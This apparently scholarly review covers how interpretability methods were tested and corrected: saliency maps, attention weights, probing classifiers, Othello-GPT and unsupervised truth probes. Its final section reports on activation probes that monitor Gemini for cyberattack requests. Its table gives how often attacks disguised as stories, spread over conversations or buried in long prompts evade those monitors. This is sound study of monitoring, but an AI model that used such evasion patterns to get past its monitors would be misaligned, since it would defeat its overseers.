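Studying a model's internals can also suggest where to look for its mistakes. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), the source of the "Donald Trump neuron", examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and found neurons that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, a written label should be able to make the model misidentify an object. When the researchers put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Another neuron responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

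Lee and colleagues want developers to use interpretability in this way before releasing a model, to find inputs that will cause trouble. The CLIP predictions were specific, surprising and correct, but someone who knew only that CLIP could read might have predicted the apple result. The dollar-sign result is better evidence for the value of looking inside the model, because that prediction came from the odd combination of things that one neuron responded to.

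### When a true explanation predicts poorly

One objection to the prediction test is that a true explanation can predict poorly because it is incomplete. In the hidden-rule experiment, relevance patching helped GPT-5.1 much more with finding the facts that mattered than with predicting decisions. For the most complicated rules, its score for naming the right facts rose from 34% to 57%, but its prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. Knowing that a decision depends on horsepower, for example, doesn't help much in predicting it without the cut-off.

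A summary can also be accurate but leave out what drives the output. Suppose a model multiplies two unrelated inputs that each average zero. Graphs of the average output against each input are both flat. They are correct, but neither helps predict the output, because the output depends on the two inputs together.

Huang, Tao and colleagues found that changing some values in early layers strongly affected the output, yet those values barely predicted whether the model would answer correctly. This is probably because the model computes them properly even when it goes wrong later. A claim about what such a value does could therefore be true and still do little to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

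As the objection says, a poor score need not refute an explanation. We should test a claim on the behaviour it is about. A claim about one early step, for example, should predict what happens when someone changes that step, even if it can't predict the final answer. But its supporters need to say in advance what it covers. If they narrow the claim after every failure, they are making the kind of ad hoc change that Lakatos criticised.

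A false explanation can still predict outputs almost perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore ask whether an explanation also matches the network's activations at each layer. Someone could claim, for example, that the networks trained by Gross and colleagues sort the four numbers and return the last one. That would predict their answers more than 99.9% of the time, but it wouldn't predict an attention head that weights each number 3.4 times as heavily as the one below it.

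## Saliency maps and attention weights

Saliency maps are the oldest of the four families of methods, so researchers have had the most time to test them. They have also checked whether some of those tests are reliable, and they have corrected several claims more than once.

### How the maps are computed

A gradient saliency map scores each input xᵢ by the derivative of the output S:

Mᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ.

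Take a small network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂), S = h₁ − h₂.

For the input (2, 1), the neurons' activations are 7 and 4, so S is 3. A small increase in x₁ raises h₁ by three times that increase and h₂ by the same amount as the increase, so the derivative of S with respect to x₁ is 3 − 1 = 2. For x₂ it is 1 − 2 = −1. The map is therefore (2, −1), meaning that increasing the first input raises the score and increasing the second lowers it.

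Guided Backpropagation changes the derivative calculation, which runs backwards from the output, by replacing any negative value at a neuron with zero. In the example, h₂ lowers the score, so its contribution is removed and the map becomes (3, 1). The second input now appears to raise the score, although it actually lowers the score. On photographs, the method produces cleaner and more attractive pictures than the plain gradient.

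Integrated Gradients deals with scores that level off. Suppose a score rises in step with an input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the score would be lower without the input. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the way).

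With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the increase in the score.

Grad-CAM works back only as far as the network's last convolutional layer, which contains a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records where in the image some pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives grid Aₖ a weight αₖ, the average derivative of the score with respect to the grid's values, and computes

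value at a position = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).

If a grid for fur has weight 0.5 and a grid for grass has weight −0.2, a position where their values are 4 and 5 gets a score of 2 − 1 = 1. Scoring every position this way produces a blurry heat map. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the heat map by multiplying it by the map from Guided Backpropagation.

### Destroying the network to see if the map changes

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random values. In one test, they randomised the layers cumulatively from the output down, making new maps at each stage. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. Their largest network was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and they trained smaller ones on images of handwritten digits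 and clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its signed scores lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible several stages later. Although Grad-CAM passed, on one of the four similarity measures its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

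In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. The maps from plain gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image) changed again. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of the digit, though many of the map's values had changed sign.

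The researchers also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. The two looked strikingly similar. To see why, they analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter. There, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are active. The pattern of active neurons is the same throughout a uniform area, such as a clear sky, and changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces a map that outlines the edges. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values also partly reproduce the image.

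These results showed that a map can look sensible without reflecting what the network learned. But the more specific claim, that some methods are insensitive to the network, needed correction.

### Was the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that when a trained network and a random one produce similar maps, the similarity may reflect the task more than the method. A handwritten digit, for example, is usually the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network would outline the digit, and a random network's map might outline it too.

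Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and again the method's maps changed with training. The paper showed example maps rather than similarity scores, so readers have to judge them by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. That judgement is much safer here because the right answer was known in advance.

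*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reported a conflict between the randomisation test and a test that replaces the 30 regions each map ranks highest with blurred patches. Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomisation test, but it was better at finding regions that mattered. Blurring the regions it chose reduced the network's score for its answer much more than blurring those chosen by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

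They gave two reasons for the conflict. First, two maps of unrelated static are very dissimilar, so a method that produced only noise would do extremely well on the randomisation test. Plain gradients are noisy, which improves their results. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations in the lower layers also tend to keep dominating the output. If two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large, then under random weights the smaller activations outweigh a positive contribution from the larger ones at most about 3% of the time.

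Binder and colleagues also pointed to an earlier finding that Integrated Gradients passes once the comparison takes the signs of the scores into account.

Both replies accept that a map that ignores the network cannot explain it. The test survives as a yes-or-no check of whether a map responds to the network at all, but the idea that a lower similarity score means a better method is refuted. The claim about Guided Backpropagation is refined. Its maps barely respond to training on ordinary pictures with one central object but can respond on other tasks.

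Researchers still rely on the test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both used top-down randomisation to check a new method and reported that the maps changed. The corrections have had less influence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* used similarity measures that ignore signs and took the low scores as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, although random noise would have scored just as well.

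### Removing the highlighted pixels

If a saliency map identifies the pixels that matter, deleting them should reduce the network's accuracy. But accuracy may also fall because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the two effects by deleting the identified pixels from every training and test image, then training new networks on the altered images. They called the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

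Deleting a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the original network had failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it had been trained on.

Hooker and colleagues then compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than deleting random ones. SmoothGrad did not help, but two of its variants, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better than random. VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy maps, and SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them.

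The poor result depends partly on how the researchers handled the signs of the scores. A pixel with a large negative score strongly affects the output but comes last in a ranking from highest to lowest. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods, those methods did slightly better than random choice. Retraining also produces a new network, which may use information that the original one ignored.

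Song, Cha and Seo (2023, presented at a workshop in 2026) found a more serious problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which is that ROAR favours maps that remove solid patches. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet in 81 comparisons, one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score 76 times and another kind 74 times. Song and colleagues also deleted 90% of the pixels in bird photographs without using a network to choose them. Retrained networks still reached 62% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% when they formed a randomly placed rectangle.

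*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised this possibility. In its experiments, Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

This casts more doubt on the success of the better methods than on the failure of the basic ones. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of the deleted area may explain part of their success. It can't easily explain why the basic methods did worse than deleting random pixels, which are scattered and form nothing like a solid patch. The claim that basic maps fail to find the informative pixels has therefore been refined, and the main qualification concerns how signs are treated. The ranking of the better methods remains open.

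### Can people use the maps?

Some researchers have asked whether the maps help people, leaving aside whether they are faithful. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a model that answers questions about pictures. The project began with *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017). Participants tried to predict whether the model would be right and what it would answer. Practice with the model improved their predictions, but explanations did not. According to Leavitt and Morcos, these explanations included saliency maps over the image and over the words of the question.

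Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. The maps helped people notice some of the image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

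*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of many kinds of explanation and found a similar pattern. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but the effects on measured understanding were mixed. The survey also cites an estimate that only about 20% of evaluations of explanation methods involve people.

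Finding shortcuts may be a more promising use than prediction. A well-known early demonstration used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But people who make such demonstrations usually know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

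They deliberately trained networks to take shortcuts. In one task, a network estimated a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, and the researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image from the youngest group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images changed the answer to "youngest" more than 85% of the time. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers then made three comparisons:

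- On images with the shortcut, did the map point to it?
- On images without the shortcut, did the maps of the faulty network look different from those of a normal one?
- Did the maps of a normal network wrongly point to the shortcut when it was present?

The maps could pick out the tag and the stripes when these were in the image, but were much less effective for the blur. On clean images, the maps of faulty and normal networks were too similar to reveal the problem. Some maps also wrongly highlighted a tag that the network did not use.

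The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned about shortcuts. Among participants who had been warned, SmoothGrad maps did not clearly help either. Only one method clearly helped them. It measured how much the model relied on a concept the user chose, and it worked only for visible shortcuts.

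*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure for the same problem and argued that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, so the negative result is not final for every method. For now, the claim that saliency maps reveal shortcuts has been refined to a narrower one, that they can help confirm a visible shortcut someone already suspects.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

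A user study may fail because of a poor display or inattentive participants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that no display can remove. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline:

M₁ + M₂ + … = f(x) − (average of f on the baseline).

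A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

For a model with one input, a baseline of 0 and a current value of 2, completeness requires the score to be f(2) − f(0). Suppose model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 2 over this range, while model B's rises from 0 to 3 when the input is 1, then falls to 2. Both get a score of 2, but a small further increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's. A loan applicant therefore can't tell from a positive score whether a higher value would help. If B's output had fallen back to 0, its score would be 0 even though the output was changing steeply.

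Bilodeau and colleagues express the limit using two success rates: how often a user correctly recognises a model with behaviour A, and how often the user correctly recognises a model with behaviour B. Someone who ignores the model and answers "A" 70% of the time gets rates of 70% and 30%, and the total is 100% however often they answer "A". The theorem shows that scores from a complete and linear method can't guarantee a higher total.

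The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, and the family of possible models must be rich enough to vary freely between that neighbourhood and those values. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and the methods work for linear models. The proof also concerns the worst case, so a user who knows that a model is smooth may do much better, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. Plain gradients distinguish A from B if the question is about a very small change. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times with different values.

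So the theorems show that, for complete and linear methods, a positive score does not imply that more of a feature would raise the output. They do not show that all saliency maps are useless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* overstates the result when it says that no attribution method can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

Other theorems concern correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that scores for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposed scoring groups of inputs instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair). For example, if height in inches and height in centimetres are both inputs, one model may use the first and an equally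 good model the second. A faithful ranking that orders the two must reverse their order between the models, so it cannot be stable.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are a natural candidate for a saliency map of text, since the position with the largest weight could be the reason for the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The weights agreed only weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of deleting words. They also kept the rest of the network fixed and often found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged.

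Changing the attention weights has little effect on a head's output when the values it combines are similar. If a head combines values v₁ and v₂ from two positions, its output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂, where the weights a₁ and a₂ add up to 1. If both values are 5, the output is 5 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse. Recurrent networks spread information from each word to its neighbours, so similar values are likely.

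Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, after training, which did not show that a trained network would ever produce them. When they trained whole networks to give similar answers with different attention, the weights could vary less. On some datasets, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so learned attention could explain little about the answers there. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave fixed weights to a simpler model that treated each word separately. Weights from ordinary training helped this model more than weights from the networks trained to have different attention, which suggests that the ordinary weights carried information about which words mattered.

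No experiment settled the dispute, because it was partly about what counts as an explanation. The alternative weights count against attention as an explanation if an explanation has to be the only one that fits, but they matter much less if it only has to be one reasonable account. Jain and Wallace had also compared attention weights with gradient scores, which other researchers were questioning at the time.

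Researchers who study the internals of transformers have mostly dropped the broad claim that attention weights explain a model's answers. They still accept the narrower claim that attention patterns show where a head takes information from, and the work on induction heads relied on it.

### Criticised methods that people still use

Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, analysed 3,488 journal articles on explainable AI published from 2017 to 2025. They grouped the articles once by the works they cite and once by their keywords, then looked for links between the two sets of groups. One group of 434 articles builds on the papers that introduced Grad-CAM and related methods, and has stable links to research on brain tumours and plant diseases. Another group of 380 articles builds on models made of decision trees and is linked to work that uses Shapley methods such as SHAP,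 including research on financial fraud. A third group of 284 articles builds on LIME and SHAP.

The largest group, with 475 articles, contains surveys and conceptual papers. Its only stable link is to the topic of explainability. Aria and colleagues conclude that the techniques move into applied fields while the conceptual literature stays within its own subjects. If criticism stays in the conceptual literature too, many applied researchers may never see it, but the study did not track where people cite the critiques. The study also can't show whether use is rising or falling, because its figures are group totals for the whole period, and the search covered only articles with a term such as "explainable AI" in the title.

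Continued use of these methods does not always show a failure to learn. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests in 2018, and Hooker and colleagues did not test it. It may well be adequate for a modest task, such as a doctor checking whether a network responded to the lung or to a label in the corner of the image. The theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues apply to SHAP when it is used to infer what would happen if an input changed, but not when it is used to divide an output into shares.

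Problems arise when people draw the conclusion that the critics ruled out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values to decide which entry requirements mattered. It concluded that requirements with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. That may be true, but it does not follow from the values, and rerunning the analysis with each requirement removed in turn would be a more direct check.

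By the refutation test, the specialists did well at finding mistakes, including mistakes in their own tests, but less well at getting other people to stop making them. Nothing forces applied researchers to notice these mistakes, because a misleading heat map doesn't make the network less accurate at, for example, detecting brain tumours. Bad maps can therefore appear in paper after paper without causing a visible failure.

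## Probing classifiers

Probes had many of the same problems as saliency maps, but research on them was more orderly. Most researchers who found a fault in the method also proposed a fix, and the next group often started from their code or data.

### Training a probe

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled examples adjusts w and b, but not the network, so that p is high when the answer is yes and low when it is no. If h is (3, 1), w is (1, −2) and b is 0, the weighted sum is 1 and p is about 0.73, so the probe answers "past tense". A nonlinear probe adds one or two layers of neurons before the final sum. Researchers then measure accuracy on examples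 that the probe has not seen.

If a linear probe predicts a property well, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. But the network may only have passed the property along from its input, or the probe, rather than the network, may have done most of the computation. A more basic doubt is that the network may not use what the probe finds.

### Networks that had learned nothing

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed ten probing tasks for networks that turn a sentence into a single list of numbers. The tasks ranged from estimating the sentence's length to identifying the tense of its main verb. For comparison, the researchers also probed untrained networks, which had random weights but used pretrained word embeddings.

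Probes on a network trained to translate English into French identified the main verb's tense 89.5% of the time. Probes on the same kind of network with random weights reached 89.2%, and probes on a plain average of the word embeddings reached 89.1%. The probes couldn't have memorised the main verbs, because no main-verb form appeared in both the training and test sentences. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the probes could infer it from the other verbs. Training the network did help with some other properties, such as whether the object was singular or plural, where accuracy rose from 81.9% to 89.1%.

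This showed that an accurate probe doesn't always reflect something the network has learned, and it supplied a better measure, the gain in accuracy over an untrained network. *No Training Required* (2019) found that random networks rivalled trained ones on tasks that mostly depended on spotting certain words. The random BERT demonstration made much the same point in 2025, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that early work on probing foreshadowed its test. Researchers evidently knew about the problem for years without routinely comparing trained networks with untrained ones.

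### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also do well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much memorising a probe could do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They then defined

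selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The probes were tested on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The untrained network in the table had random weights but used ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Probe | Layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden neurons | ELMo, first | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
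| 10 hidden neurons | ELMo, first | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was far better at learning the control task's random tags. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better for parts of speech, but Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes there might rely more on recognising individual words. Probes on the second layer were hardly more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but they were much more selective.

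Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Other researchers accepted the need for a control but questioned this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal probe for the control task would only memorise each word's tag. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argued that a researcher can game either accuracy or simplicity, and should report the trade-off between them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its method of reading out properties through prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, so it looked the least selective, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

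The exact formula is therefore open to dispute, but researchers have kept the idea. Barez and colleagues still present it as a standard check in 2026. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted it to a new problem. The researchers used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising only a state's position. To test for this, the researchers assigned random labels to positions instead of words in one control, and shuffled the real labels within each position in another. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control.

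### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, extended Hewitt and Liang's code and used their data. Their idea was to measure how hard a probe has to work as well as how well it does. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If she sends a probe first, the cost is

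total bits = bits to describe the probe + sum of −log₂ p(correct label).

Sending a label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and 3 bits if the probe gives it one eighth. A big probe that memorises everything reduces the bits needed for the labels, but the probe itself takes many bits to send. In another version, Alice sends the labels in batches and Bob retrains a probe after each batch, so the total number of bits is low if a few examples are enough to learn the rule. The two versions gave similar results.

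On ELMo's first layer, the probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths differed far more, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embeddings. Accuracy was misleadingly higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

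Researchers had previously made trained and random networks easier to tell apart by using smaller probes or less training data. Voita and Titov could explain why both methods worked, because each indirectly penalized the effort a probe needed to do its task. Their measure agreed with the earlier results and required fewer arbitrary choices, but it still couldn't show whether the network used the information the probe found.

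### Present but unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help the networks choose an answer. They then probed the networks with Conneau and colleagues' tense task. A simple network that adds up word embeddings still scored 82.2%, compared with 82.36% for the same network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

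Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, the simple network's probing accuracy fell from 83.74% to 60.14%, which was still better than guessing. In artificial tasks, the networks even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an intervention. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. For a direction w of length 1, the removal is

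h′ = h − (w · h)w.

If h is (3, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). The weighted sum w · h′ is zero, so a probe that uses only this sum gets no information from h′. The researchers then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction, intact (%) | Random removal (%) | Targeted removal (%) |
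|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |

BERT depends on part-of-speech information, since removing it did much more damage than removing information at random. The probe for phrase starts was also accurate, but removing the information it detected did no harm. Together with Ravichander and colleagues' result, this finding refuted the claim that an accurate probe shows what a network uses.

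The evidence on individual properties is uneven. Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical relations matter, but they removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage. In the experiments shown here, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, slightly more than random removal did, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries after all. The method also misses nonlinear information and can remove properties correlated with the target.

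Within a year, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) refined the method further by changing the encoded information instead of only deleting it, so a researcher can predict the direction of the effect as well as whether there is one.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip a row of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet its top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time, so the network hadn't simply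 memorised games.

The researchers then tried to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, little better than on a random network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on a random network. The researchers also edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

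Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same trained network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. (Wattenberg had also worked on the original study.) They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for linear probes on the colours.

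The wording matters because a nonlinear probe can compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot. If a disc counts as +1 when it is mine and −1 when it is yours, and the turn counts as +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the disc's colour is the product of the two, with +1 for black. No weighted sum of two numbers equals their product in all four cases.

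Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's representation of the board by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. After they flipped a disc this way, the predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors when compared with the new board, down from 2.72 without the edit. The earlier, more complicated editing method did about as well, with an average of 0.12 errors.

In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda presented this as a predictive success for the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. The hypothesis led the researchers to look for something the original evidence seemed to rule out. But it didn't predict which description of the board would work, and a hypothesis is hard to disprove if researchers can redefine the target after every failure. The successful edits are better evidence, because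 they tested the directions on behaviour the probes were not trained to match.

Later work kept the claim that the network represents and uses the board, but refuted the claim that the representation is not linear. Li and colleagues' measurements were still sound. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated them, and its linear probes scored 74.5% on colours and 98.6% on "mine" and "theirs". It also calculated how well someone could guess the board without working out which discs had flipped. The colour probe did worse than that baseline, while the "mine" and "theirs" probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over it.

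Other researchers have confirmed the linear result and built on it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found it even in a one-layer network, and *MetaOthello* (2026) found it in networks trained on games with altered rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) started from the linear board to search for neurons that follow rules of the game, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) used the network to study how to detect rule violations. The account is still incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves before it computes the whole board, so it probably has a shortcut as well.

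### Looking for truth without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had a more ambitious aim in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find out what a language model knows to be true without telling the probe any of the answers. They took each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimise

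(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term of the probe's loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. The second term's penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. On average, the probe was more accurate than asking the model directly.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) with a proof that many other properties pass the same test. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe that gives 1 and 0 when the property is present and 0 and 1 when it is absent has no penalty. A linear probe can't express every such rule, so the proof alone doesn't show that the problem arises in practice. But when the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, the probe often sorted the texts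 by that word instead of by the right answer.

This is another case of non-identifiability. It refuted the claim that logical consistency is enough to identify a model's knowledge, but it did not show that models lack an internal representation of truth. The method can still find one if truth is the most prominent property that meets the consistency requirement.

### Probes as monitors

Someone who uses a probe only as an alarm needs it to detect the right thing, even when the inputs change, but doesn't need to know whether the network uses the information. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Such a probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth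 as much as having another language model read every request.

The table gives the error rates, in percent, of a simple linear probe, the probe the researchers selected, and a language model they prompted to do the same job.

| Type of request | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
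| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

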